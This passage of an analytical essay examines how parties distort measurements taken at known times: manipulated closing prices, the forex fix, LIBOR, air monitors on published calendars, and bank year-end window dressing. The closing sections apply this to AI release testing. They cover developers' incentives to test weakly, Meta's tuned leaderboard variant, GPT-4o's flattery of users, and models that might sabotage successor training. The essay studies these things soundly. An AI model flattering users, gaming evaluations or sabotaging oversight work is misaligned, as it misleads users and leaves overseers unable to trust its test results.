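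The 1% estimate is much less secure than the finding about dates, which is consistent with the fund returns that Carhart and colleagues studied. Their study did not rely on prosecutions, whereas the 1% estimate extrapolates from only eight legal cases to hundreds of times as many instances as regulators prosecuted. In the doctoral thesis *Closing price manipulation and the integrity of stock exchanges*, Putniņš concludes that manipulation is more common on large exchanges but that regulators catch a larger share of it on small ones. Only two of the eight cases involved the New York Stock Exchange, which supplied more than half of the closing prices in the comparison, so the overall figure relies heavily on the model's estimate for New York.

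Comerton-Forde and Putniņš tested the model by leaving out each legal case in turn and predicting it from the others. Given one prosecuted instance and one other closing price, the model ranked the prosecuted one as more likely to be manipulated about 90% of the time. It can therefore detect manipulation like the instances that regulators prosecute, but nobody can run the same test on manipulation that was never prosecuted.

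### A market in a laboratory

Court records can't show how a market would have behaved if everyone had left the price alone. In an experiment, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš had 96 students trade an imaginary share on computers, in groups of 12 and rounds of 200 seconds. The share was worth 20, 40 or 80 units of play money, and each student started the round knowing one value it did not have. If it was worth 40, half the group knew that it wasn't worth 20 and the other half knew that it wasn't worth 80. Together the students had enough information to work out the true value, and prices usually moved towards it during the round.

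In some sessions, one student became a manipulator in half of the rounds. The others knew that this could happen, but not when or to whom. The manipulator received 250 units, plus 15 for each unit that the round's last price was above the median price. Losses on the manipulator's own trades didn't count, so the main limit on how far the manipulator could push the price was the cash available.

Manipulators tended to sell shares in the middle of the round to raise cash, then buy heavily in the last ten seconds. Prices had been getting more accurate but became sharply less accurate in the last 20 seconds. By the end, manipulation had added about 10 units to the average error, or half the share's value when it was worth 20 and an eighth when it was worth 80.

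In an earlier experiment by Hanson and colleagues, six of the 12 traders had a reason to raise the price throughout the round. They failed to distort it because the other six traded against them. In the later experiment, a single manipulator who cared only about the last price succeeded against 11 others. This comes close to a direct test of the third premise, that a brief push can take few resources even when a sustained one would take many. The comparison is imperfect because the manipulators in the earlier experiment also bore the gains and losses on their own trades.

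The possibility of manipulation harmed the market even when nobody was manipulating it. In sessions without manipulators, the gap between the best buying and selling prices averaged about 20% of the share's price. It was eight to ten percentage points wider in sessions where a manipulator might appear, including rounds when none did. Students also offered fewer shares and traded less. In an honest market, a large purchase suggests that the buyer knows something, but these students couldn't tell whether it meant anything.

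They were also poor at spotting manipulators. After each round they guessed whether one had been present, and they were right 53% of the time. When one had been present, they did no better than chance.

Another version of the experiment introduced a penalty. If at least eight of the other 11 students guessed that the manipulator had traded, the manipulator lost the amount that the push would have earned. With this penalty, 22% of potential manipulators chose not to trade. The rest bought less, and most often bought in the second-to-last ten seconds instead of the last ten. Manipulation no longer significantly affected the accuracy of prices, but the penalty did not reassure the other traders, and the gap between buying and selling prices stayed about nine points wider than in sessions without manipulators.

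Stronger enforcement also seems to deter manipulators in real markets. The 2014 study estimates that a 1% increase in a regulator's budget per listed share reduces closing-price manipulation by 2% and raises the prosecution rate by 1.5%.

### Currency dealers and the 4pm fix

Unlike the students, currency dealers could talk to each other. In November 2014, British and American regulators fined Citibank, HSBC, JPMorgan, Royal Bank of Scotland and UBS over what their dealers had discussed in private chat rooms.

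Dealers at different banks, using names such as "The Cartel" and "The A-team", told one another about their clients' orders before the fixes, according to Fortune's *Banks fined $3.2 billion to settle forex manipulation claims* (2014). The US derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2014), found that they had also coordinated their trading in attempts to manipulate benchmark rates. WealthBriefing reported that the 4pm fix was one of the main targets.

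Suppose a dealer has client orders to buy €300 million at the fix, and buys euros early in the hope of pushing the rate up. If dealers at other banks are about to sell €500 million, the rate may fall and the early purchases will lose money. Asking the other dealers about their orders removes much of that risk. It also lets dealers with orders in the same direction act together, and in the simple model a group with twice the position has four times as much to gain.

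To influence the 4pm currency fix, dealers had to move a far smaller market than the daily turnover of $5.3 trillion suggests, because the fix then depended on a single minute of trading. Spread evenly over 24 hours, that turnover was less than $4 billion a minute across all currencies. This is only a rough guide, since the minute used for the fix was busier than average.

The CFTC's penalties came to $1.475 billion, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, imposed a further £1.115 billion. The FCA fined the banks for failing to control their currency traders between 2008 and 2013, while the CFTC accused them of attempted manipulation, which the banks neither admitted nor denied, according to BuzzFeed News' *6 Banks Fined Over $4 Billion For Manipulating Foreign Exchange Markets*. Because an attempt need not succeed, the size of the penalties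 doesn't show how often the dealers moved the fix, or how far. Barclays settled later and paid the CFTC $400 million in 2015, an amount partly due to the delay.

In May 2015, Citigroup, JPMorgan, Barclays and Royal Bank of Scotland agreed to plead guilty in the United States to conspiring to manipulate the prices of dollars and euros, according to ABA Journal's *Five banks agree to pay $5.6B for conspiring to manipulate currency*. The Los Angeles Times' *5 global banks to pay $5.7 billion in fines over currency manipulation* (2015) quotes an earlier remark by a Barclays trader, "If you ain't cheating, you ain't trying".

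The case would have been much harder to make without the chat messages, because honest hedging before the fix also moves the rate. If many clients want to buy on the same day, the rate can rise a long way without any collusion. The affair also provides little evidence about whether dealers distorted the fix more than rates at other times of day, because these cases were about benchmarks. But it does show that a market's size is limited protection when traders can find out beforehand whether orders are mostly to buy or to sell.

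### LIBOR, where nobody had to trade

The fifth bank in the 2015 settlement, UBS, agreed to plead guilty to manipulating LIBOR. Because that rate came from banks' own estimates of their borrowing costs, a bank could move it without buying or selling anything.

In the simple model, c is then close to zero and the best push, Q/c, is very large. In practice, a bank had to stay near the other banks' estimates to avoid suspicion. The main downside of a false report was the risk of exposure.

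This affects the timing as well as the size of the distortion. A trader who wants to hold up a share price has to keep buying, but a bank that gave a false estimate on Monday could repeat it on Tuesday without losing money on any trades. Traders who needed a certain rate for a contract still had a reason to ask for it on a particular day. But banks that wanted to look sound during the financial crisis needed low figures for as long as lenders were nervous, and could keep submitting them. Where distortion costs little to sustain for months, the third premise fails and there is much less reason to concentrate it at one moment.

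False reports also leave none of the traces that researchers look for in share prices. They cause no burst of late trades, and the rate need not return to its earlier level the next morning if the bank repeats the false figure. To detect a false report, an investigator has to compare the estimate with what the bank actually paid to borrow, or find the message in which someone asked for the false figure.

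## Whether irreversibility is needed: pollution monitors and bank reporting dates

The fourth premise of the explanation is that nobody revisits the consequence once the moment has passed. Closing prices and currency fixes are a poor test of this premise because they nearly always satisfy it. A fund doesn't normally recalculate its March fee in April, and a contract settled at the 4pm rate stays settled. A better test needs a consequence that a regulator reconsiders on a schedule, so that the measured party can lose its gain the following year.

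A consequence can be final because it cannot be undone, because it is hard to undo, or because nobody revisits it even though it would be easy to undo, as with Wanger's extra fees.

A decision can be more reversible for one party than for another. If a county passes an air-quality test it should have failed, the regulator can correct the mistake later, but a resident who developed heart disease in the meantime may stay ill. The measured party's incentive to distort the test depends on the consequence it cares about, here the county's legal status.

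### Air monitors that run every sixth day

Under the Clean Air Act, every US county must keep the fine particles in its air below national limits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checks this with a network of more than 1,200 monitoring sites, and each year it classifies counties as meeting the limits or not. A county that fails faces stricter permits for its factories, and it can lose federal money for roads if it keeps failing.

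Most of these monitors draw air through a filter, which a technician has to collect and a laboratory has to analyse. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $41,000 a year to run every day and $21,000 to run every sixth day. To save money, it let many sites run only every sixth day, on dates it published before the year began. Because a week has seven days, this schedule falls on each day of the week equally often, so weekly patterns such as weekend traffic can't make the monitored days cleaner than the others.

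*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared monitored and unmonitored days using a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10:30 each morning and measures how much sunlight the particles in the air block, whether or not the monitor below is running. In the areas around 1,193 monitoring sites between 2001 and 2013, the air was 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days, about the same as the usual gap between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was similar across the five unmonitored days in each cycle, dropped on the monitored day and returned to normal the next, much as share prices fell back after a quarter-end.

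Zou then looked at places where nobody had a reason to clean up for the monitor, and found no gap around sites that ran every day. There was also no gap around more than 800 sites that measured toxic pollutants, mostly on the same six-day calendar, but whose readings had no legal limit. When a six-day site closed for good, the gap around it disappeared, although the calendar still listed the days it would have run.

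After a monitor closed, pollution rose on the days it used to run and barely changed on the others. This suggests that emissions had been falling on monitored days and then returning to normal, rather than shifting to the days in between. The evidence for this is less firm, though, because shifting a 1.6% cut evenly onto the other five days would raise each by only about 0.3%, which would be hard to detect.

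The gap was largest where a county was in danger of exceeding the annual limit, which was then 15 micrograms of particles per cubic metre. It was more than 7% after a month that averaged above that level. Zou found no gap when pollution was far below the limit. The earlier model of a fixed prize predicts this, since a county well inside the limit gains nothing from a cleaner reading.

Counties with a high share of jobs in wood products were also more likely to have large gaps. Wood-product plants use only about 60% of their capacity, so they have room to change their schedules, whereas coal power plants often run around the clock and would find it very expensive to slow down for a day. In the model's terms, c is lower for the wood-product plants.

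### Why a three-year average didn't prevent it

The main limits apply to three-year averages, which seems to protect strongly against anyone who cleans up for a day. A monitor that samples every sixth day takes about 61 readings a year, or 183 over three years, so a cleaner reading on one day lowers the average by only 1/183 of that day's improvement.

But the calendar shows all 183 monitored days in advance. Suppose the air contains 16 micrograms of particles per cubic metre on every unmonitored day and 14.9 on every monitored day, a gap of about 7%. The monitor's three-year average is 14.9, so the county meets the limit of 15. The average over all days, which is what people breathe, is 15.8. Extending the average to ten years would change neither figure, because the monitor would still skip five of every six days.

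Averaging makes distortion take more effort, since someone has to cut emissions 183 times instead of once. This may be one reason the typical gap was small and the large gaps followed bad months.

The size of the gap tracked pollution in the previous month but not in the five months before that, which is hard to explain by the three-year average alone. That average gives every month about the same weight, so a county that was calculating carefully would respond to its total so far. A second limit may explain the pattern. It applies to the 98th percentile of each year's readings, also averaged over three years. With about 61 readings a year, that is roughly the second-highest reading. After a bad month, the next monitored day is more likely to produce one of the year's highest readings, so the county has more reason to cut pollution that day. Officials may also simply react to the latest bad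 news.

### Local warnings

Zou doubts that factories coordinated this among themselves. The EPA judges the county rather than the individual plant, an area may have many polluters, and polluters usually can't easily get last month's monitor readings. Local governments have the readings and share the consequences if the county fails.

Many local agencies also have a tool that leaves a public record. When they expect bad air, they declare an "Action Day" and ask people to drive less and use less energy. Officials use the forecast to decide, but they have some discretion. Zou collected 6,232 of these warnings from 2004 to 2013, counting only the first day of each episode. A warning was about 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day than on an unmonitored one.

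That is only about 100 extra warnings in ten years, far too few to explain the national gap. Their effect on the air is also limited, since Zou found that daily traffic falls by only 1.5% to 3% when a warning is issued. But it is hard to see why the warnings would follow the calendar unless some officials were using it to time them. These officials tended to be in states that had previously failed to meet the limits and contested the EPA's decision.

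These warnings also show that distortion can be legal. Each may have been justified by the forecast, and people who heeded it breathed cleaner air that day. The reading was still misleading, because residents got less help on equally bad days when the monitor was off.

### The Inspector General's figures

The EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, later examined the same problem in *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), which covers 1,187 sites between 2014 and 2020. It uses a model to estimate daily particle levels near the ground from satellite images, weather data and monitor readings. When a monitor was off, the estimate was about 9% higher around sites that run every third day and about 4% higher around sites that are supposed to run every day.

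The Inspector General's analysis doesn't simply confirm Zou's result. It was inconclusive at six-day sites, where Zou's main finding lies. At three-day sites, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero, although a gap did appear at the sites far from any daily monitor.

The two studies cover different years and sort days differently. Zou sorted them by the monitoring calendar, which the EPA fixed in advance, so it can't depend on the day's pollution. The Inspector General's staff sorted them by whether the monitor was running. A monitor can be off for reasons related to the weather or the pollution, and local agencies could schedule maintenance for days when they expect high pollution. The calendar can't explain the 4% gap, because daily sites have no scheduled days off. The model also uses monitor readings as an input, so its estimates might shift when a monitor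 is off. Zou's comparison is better evidence on the narrower question of whether people respond to a published date.

The office also examined 877 sites individually. Of the 423 that ran intermittently at some point, 151 had significantly dirtier air when they were off, compared with 22 of the 609 that ran daily. Of these 173 sites, 31 meet the stricter 2024 limit of 9 micrograms but would fail it if their readings were adjusted for this difference.

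The EPA Office of Inspector General said that its analyses "do not indicate malicious behavior at any specific site". Some sites had cleaner air when the monitor was off, which nobody has a motive to arrange, so innocent causes presumably also explain some of the cases where the air was dirtier. Industry representatives told the EPA that adjusting production to the calendar would not be economical. The EPA responded that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses. It had already agreed to stop posting the calendar, and did so in December 2024.

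The office's one example of a suspected company involved frequent air readings, not the monitoring calendar. In 2017, Texas gave a company air readings at five-minute intervals, and a national news organisation reported an allegation that the company had used them to adjust its emissions and keep a nearby monitor's readings down. Oklahoma had given the same company similar access and withdrew it after receiving a separate allegation. If the allegations are true, a company that can watch the reading as it forms and respond fast enough doesn't strictly need to know the date in advance.

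### Banks that shrink in December

Air quality is an imperfect test of the fourth premise, because failing the standard has some lasting effects. The EPA can restore a county's status, but a factory can't recover the money it spent on new equipment. The rules for very large banks are a better test, because their consequences come closer to resetting every year.

If one of these banks failed, it could cause others to fail. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, through which central banks and supervisors set international standards, therefore requires them to hold extra capital, meaning more shareholder money to absorb losses. The amount depends on a score. For each of about a dozen measures, such as total size, lending across borders and holdings of derivatives, supervisors calculate the bank's share of the total for all the large banks they assess. The score is a weighted average of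 these shares, in basis points, so a bank with 2% of everything would score 200.

According to the Basel Committee, a score of 130 puts a bank on the list and adds 1% of its risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for risk) to the capital it needs. The surcharge rises to 1.5% at 230, 2% at 330, 2.5% at 430 and 3.5% at 530. Most of the data come from the last day of the bank's financial year. Year-end figures determined nearly 87% of the version of the score studied in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* (Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, 2021).

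A bank close to one of these lines can let some contracts lapse in December and take on new ones in January. Changing a balance sheet for the reporting date and changing it back afterwards is called window dressing. US regulators were already accusing banks of it soon after the Civil War.

Garcia and colleagues approximated the scores of 166 European Union banks every quarter from late 2014 to early 2020. At the end of the year, the scores of banks on the list fell by nearly 20 basis points on average, and some fell by more than 70. Across the whole sample, the average drop was about five basis points. Without the year-end drop, as many as 13 banks would have faced higher requirements in at least one year, including three that would have joined the list. The estimated saving for those 13 banks was more than €31 billion of capital a year.

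Banks have other reasons to shrink in December, since some taxes and insurance contributions depend on year-end figures and customers may be adjusting their own accounts. But these reasons don't easily explain why the drop was larger among listed banks with less capital to spare. Some listed banks also face a national surcharge, and only the higher of the national and international surcharges applies. Where the national surcharge was at least as high, a lower international score would not have reduced a bank's capital requirement. Garcia and colleagues found no unusual drop among these banks compared with other banks that report data for the score.

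Naylor, Corrias and Welz, in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, tried to separate the effect of the score from everything else that happens in December. They used quarterly data on 70 of the world's largest banks from 2010 to 2022, and compared banks that expected to land just below a line with banks that were above a line or far from one. Before the surcharges took effect in 2016, the two groups shrank by similar amounts at year-end. Afterwards, the banks just below a line shrank considerably more.

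The comparison focuses on privately traded derivatives, which banks can add and drop quickly. By the end of the period, their total value was falling by almost €70 trillion at year-end, and Naylor and colleagues attribute about €30 trillion of this to the score. These sums are the face values used to calculate payments, and the amounts at risk are much smaller. Naylor and colleagues are more cautious about short-term secured loans, where they found a similar pattern that depended more on the type of bank.

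The strongest response came from banks just below a line, although the fixed-prize model gives the strongest incentive to banks above it. One possible explanation is that a bank can't know exactly where it will land, because its score depends on what every other bank does. A bank that expects to land just below the line therefore has reason to build in some margin. The study's method may also contribute, because it predicts each bank's position starting from the previous year's official score, which already includes any window dressing. A bank that shrank to get under the line the previous December will therefore appear to be just below it, and will have to shrink again to stay there.

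When one bank window-dresses by reducing its derivatives for the reporting date, the total shrinks and every other bank's share rises. An honest bank can then move to a higher surcharge without having grown, which gives it a reason to window-dress too.

Naylor and colleagues were writing in their own names, but the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) also concludes that banks temporarily lower some of their figures to reduce their scores. The Committee proposed using averages over the year instead of year-end figures, and the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) proposed the same for the largest American banks. Under the Committee's *Instructions for the end-2025 G-SIB assessment exercise* (2026), banks still report year-end data.

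The surcharge can be revised. In the 2025 list, Bank of America's and Industrial and Commercial Bank of China's surcharges rose and Deutsche Bank's fell, according to Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment*. Yet several of the European banks fell below a threshold year after year. An annual review doesn't discourage this, because each review uses data from 31 December and not from the months in between.

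### How much finality adds

So distortion can concentrate on a known date even when the consequence is reversible and temporary. The fourth premise is too strong, because it is enough that nothing between readings can change the outcome before the next one. The other premises are better supported. The gap in air quality disappeared when no legal limit applied to the readings, and the unusual drop in bank scores disappeared when another rule set the surcharge.

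Irreversibility could still make the incentive stronger, and it certainly changes what an overseer should do. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered a planner who has to decide whether to develop a natural area without knowing how valuable it will prove to be. The planner can preserve the area now and still develop it next year, but can't undo development. Preservation therefore has an additional value, now usually called option value, because the planner can act on whatever they learn later. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck (1994) applied the idea to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty*. A company that can't recover the cost of a factory should sometimes wait to build it, even if it already looks profitable.

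Suppose an overseer has to decide whether to approve a product that will sell for ten months. Each month, the product brings a benefit of 1 if it is safe and does damage of 4 if it is harmful. The overseer will learn which it is after one month, whether or not the product is on sale. Waiting therefore gives up a benefit of 1 if the product is safe and avoids a loss of L if it is harmful. If p is the chance that it is harmful, approving now is better than waiting only when 1 − p > pL, or p < 1/(1 + L).

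| After approving a harmful product, the overseer | Loss, L | Approve now only if the chance of harm is below |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraws it after a month at no cost | 4 | 20% |
| Withdraws it after a month at a cost of 6 | 10 | 9.1% |
| Cannot withdraw it | 40 | 2.4% |
| Could withdraw it but never checks | 40 | 2.4% |

An overseer who can't reverse the decision should want much stronger evidence of safety before making it. The cases in the last two rows are equally bad, but the overseer can avoid the last one by promising to check after a month and keeping the promise.

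The seller earns 1 for every month the product is on sale and could distort the first test to get immediate approval. If the product is safe, this gains the seller one month of sales, because the overseer would have approved it a month later anyway. If the product is harmful and the overseer can withdraw it, the seller also gains one month. But if the approval is final, the seller of a harmful product gains all ten months.

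Finality therefore raises the stake tenfold, but only for a seller whose product should fail. In the fixed-prize model, a prize ten times as large makes it worth closing a shortfall about three times as large. The stake is the same whether the overseer can't withdraw the product or never checks it, because either way the product stays on sale for ten months.

This assumes the seller doesn't pay for the damage. A seller who expects to pay in full would lose 40, four times what it earns, by getting a harmful product approved permanently, so it would want an accurate test as much as the overseer does. With partial liability, the result depends on how much of the damage the seller expects to pay for.

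The overseer can also make matters worse by asking for more evidence through a higher pass mark on the same test, on the same known day. Some sellers who would previously have passed easily will now fall just short. This gives them a reason to distort the result, and they gain more from doing so if the approval is final. Evidence from another time or another source avoids this problem because distorting the result on the day of the test doesn't affect that evidence.

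Neither the air data nor the bank data can show how large the effect of finality is, because in both cases the regulator reconsiders the outcome every year. Decisions that happen only once are also harder to study. A 1.6% dip in pollution would be undetectable in any single six-day cycle, and Zou could detect it only because the calendar repeated for 13 years across more than a thousand monitors. A one-off approval produces no such series, so a lack of documented distortion around such decisions would be only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

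## How a release gate bears on the developer who runs the tests

An AI developer usually designs the tests for its own model, runs them, interprets the results and decides whether to release the model. It also earns the revenue if the model goes on sale. A fund manager, by contrast, doesn't decide how the exchange computes a closing price, and a county doesn't design the monitor that samples its air. So the developer has much more control over its test results than Eric Wanger had over closing prices. Its gain from using that control depends on how final the release is, and the restraint it needs depends on the consequences of distorting the results.

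### How final a release is

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, and people who download them can train the model to stop refusing requests and run it without the filters a company would use on its own servers. The same problems can arise if someone steals the weights of a model that runs on the company's servers.

A hosted release is easier to reverse. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April and three days later began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

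This withdrawal was easy because the old version was still available and nobody had depended on the new one for long. But it did not help people who had already acted on bad advice.

OpenAI acted quickly because the fault was obvious and users complained in public. Someone who gets useful help with a weapon will not complain, so a company might leave a model that gives such help on sale for months, even though it could withdraw it in a day. If the company never reconsiders the release, an overseer is no better off than if the release were irreversible.

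A company can also stop using a model internally at any time, but the model may already have written code or helped to train its successor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that might sabotage such work and so make a later catastrophe more likely. It adds that irreversible sabotage would generally be sabotage that nobody noticed, so how reversible the damage is depends largely on whether anyone checks.

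Internal use often has no launch day either. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied unreleased Anthropic models. To place them on the same timeline as released ones, it used the day most employees got access, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). One internal model, Model 2, will probably never face a release test, because Anthropic has no plans to ship it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, its policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination.

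### Distortion that saves money

The trader in the earlier example had to spend £0.25 million to move the closing price, whereas a developer can get a more favourable result by doing less work.

Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten. Testers who allow a single attempt at each of many such tasks will record a success rate of about 10%. If they allow ten attempts and count a task as solved when any of them works, the rate rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the threshold is 50%, the model falls far below it on the first test and above it on the second. The second test is closer to what a determined attacker would do, since attackers can try as often as they like, but it costs up to ten times as much to run.

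Each extra week of testing also delays the revenue from the release, so a developer that stops early launches sooner and is less likely to find something that would prevent the launch. In the simple model, distortion always has a downside for whoever does it, which limits how much they distort. Here distortion can itself be a benefit, and the developer holds back only because it wants to know the answer or fears that someone else will find it.

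Test results are often ambiguous, and a developer loses nothing by reading them leniently. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, so it had to weigh good scores against a vague worry, and it launched. It later called this the wrong decision. There is no sign of deceit in OpenAI's account, and a company with no interest in launching might have made the same choice, but one that wanted to launch would probably make it more often.

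Intent is even harder to infer than it was for currency dealers, because an overworked team that skips a technique gets the same low score as a team whose manager told it to skip it.

The ease of weak testing also changes the prediction about timing. Like a bank submitting false LIBOR estimates, a developer can test weakly every time, with no special effort before a release. But it can't control what happens once a model is public, when many people will try to get more out of it than the testers did and some will publish what they find.

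In October 2024, Anthropic changed two of the testing requirements in its policy. The original 2023 policy told testers to use 1% of compute to bring out a model's abilities and to keep a sixfold buffer between the model and the threshold. The new version asked them to match the effort expected of an attacker and to estimate informally what further progress would add. According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic made these changes because specific methods go out of date and the science of evaluation couldn't yet support a precise buffer. Both reasons are plausible, but the new effort requirement leaves more room for a lenient reading, because an auditor can check whether a company used 1% of its compute, while the effort expected of an attacker is a matter of judgement.

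The second change lengthened the interval between tests to six months so that teams wouldn't have to rush. A fourfold rise in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) would trigger an earlier test. But with the longer interval, a model may improve for almost six months while the company relies on an old result.

### Pressure on the people who assess risk

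Direct evidence about the developer's incentives is rare because it has to come from an insider. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026, provided some when he explained why he had wanted the rewrite.

Under the old policy, certain test results would have required Anthropic to protect its model weights against state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought its models might well produce such results within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something almost as drastic. He also doubted that a pause by one company would do the public much good.

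He said he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He didn't think that Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

Karnofsky had been arguing for the change for about a year, so he had a reason to emphasise the old policy's faults. But a company doesn't benefit when one of its own staff says that its risk assessments were under pressure. His account is good evidence that the incentive existed and that people noticed it, but it is no evidence that any particular result was wrong. As the person describing the decisions, he was also badly placed to judge whether they were reasonable.

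The fixed-prize model predicts that a larger prize makes it worth closing a larger shortfall. Anthropic's record allows a rough comparison between two thresholds. In May 2025 it introduced stronger safeguards against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after further work that included a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. It had therefore resolved an ambiguous result cautiously, at some expense. The difference may be that those safeguards were achievable, whereas the next set would have stopped the company's main business. Two thresholds are too few to establish a pattern, and Anthropic never faced the consequences of crossing the second.

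Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed much of what the company could gain by distorting its test results. It turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and dropped the implied promise to pause if the company couldn't meet them on its own. Anthropic argued that if only the careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. The company now instead publishes a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has a new model to release. Karnofsky expected honest reports to be easier to write when no conclusion would trigger such a heavy penalty.

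The air-quality data support this reasoning, since the gap disappeared where the readings had no legal limit. But without a limit, nobody had to clean up in response to those readings. Removing the consequences of a threshold removes the incentive to distort the result, but it also removes the protection the threshold provides.

Critics focused on that loss. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that nothing in the new policy has to happen before a release, and that Anthropic itself decides whether its argument for safety is strong enough. He also thought three to six months was a long interval for a company that releases a model every two months. The policy partly addresses this last concern by requiring a separate analysis whenever Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model.

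Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, agree that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold. They worry that the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that the reports still depend largely on what it chooses to disclose. Yet they ended up more favourable to the new policy than they were at first. The old policy had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors weren't matching them, and Williams and Freund think the company would probably have used it rather than pause. Anthropic would then have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk to what competitors were already creating, even if they added a lot.

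The second risk report, published in August 2026, was frank in some respects. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed, as The Next Web reported, that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not covered a large set of contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Testing the filters before release would not have revealed this, because the filters existed but weren't running everywhere. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to doubt the value of periodic reports.

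### A threshold of two

The August report was less frank in one passage, about a result very close to a threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, AI research reaches a threshold when the company observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, AI's own contribution is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate.

In its public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa quotes both versions. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

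In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The wide range of estimates shows how much discretion Anthropic had. METR also compared the speed of progress in the period up to October 2026 with that between March 2024 and October 2025.

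| Source of the estimate | How many times faster |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, covering the period to July | "Not yet" 2 |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private report | 1.97 |
| METR's main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 (between 1.5 and 2.8) |
| The same analysis under other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Rates that would not have surprised METR in October | 1.3 to 3 |

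These figures don't all measure exactly what the policy's threshold measures, and METR's main analysis reflects later models. But with evidence this uncertain, an assessor could defend an answer above or below two without misstating any number. The public sentence was probably accurate as a central estimate, but it left out the uncertainty, which mattered to anyone who wanted to know whether the company had reached a warning threshold.

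It is hard to say why Anthropic worded it that way. The policy requires an outside review if a report covers a model that has crossed this threshold and the public version omits important information, which gave the company some reason to stay below two. But METR had begun its outside assessment on 12 August, two days before the report came out, so avoiding scrutiny is not a convincing motive. Anthropic may have been reluctant to announce a milestone it wasn't sure of. A careful scientist might do the same, though a warning threshold is supposed to give notice before the evidence is conclusive.

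The developer also defines the threshold. Anthropic revised its definition of this one in April and again on 8 July, a week before the cutoff date for the models covered in its August report. The July revision clarified that the company would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but overall progress was steady or slowing. Anthropic explained the change publicly and said that the threshold had been difficult to define, but a trader could not make a similar change to a contract's settlement clause a week before it pays out.

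The February report had received similar criticism. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and found weaknesses in the staff survey behind it.

On 10 November, five days after METR's reviews appeared, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. According to a document dated 9 November, its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

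By Karnofsky's reasoning, a company will more readily admit to crossing a line when the admission will do it less harm, and this case fits. But the models had improved since July, an outside evaluator had just published its own conclusion, and investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. Any one of these might have been enough to prompt the admission.

### When the tested version isn't the released one

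A good score that disappears when someone tests the version the public gets is the closest AI equivalent of a share price that falls back after the close.

In April 2025, Meta published the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. In the announcement, it cited a score of 1,417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick second. But Meta had earned it with an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, not the version it published. When LMArena tested the published version, it came 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the first version was customised to please voters.

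Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, and the votes for it were real. The score was misleading because readers took it to describe the model they could download.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, describes a less visible form of selection, in which LMArena let some developers test models privately and publish only the scores they liked. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested in the months before Llama 4. Suppose 27 variants were equally good and the random error in each score had a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score would then be about 20 points too high on average, even though every test was honest. Real variants differ in quality, so choosing the top scorer also produces some genuine improvement. LMArena replied that it invited all developers to submit more models, and that it wasn't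 unfair to one developer if another ran more tests.

This was a popularity contest, not a release gate, and Meta wanted a high score. A developer that tests for dangerous abilities usually wants a low score, which it could get through the same kind of selection by trying several versions of a test and relying on the one its model did worst on.

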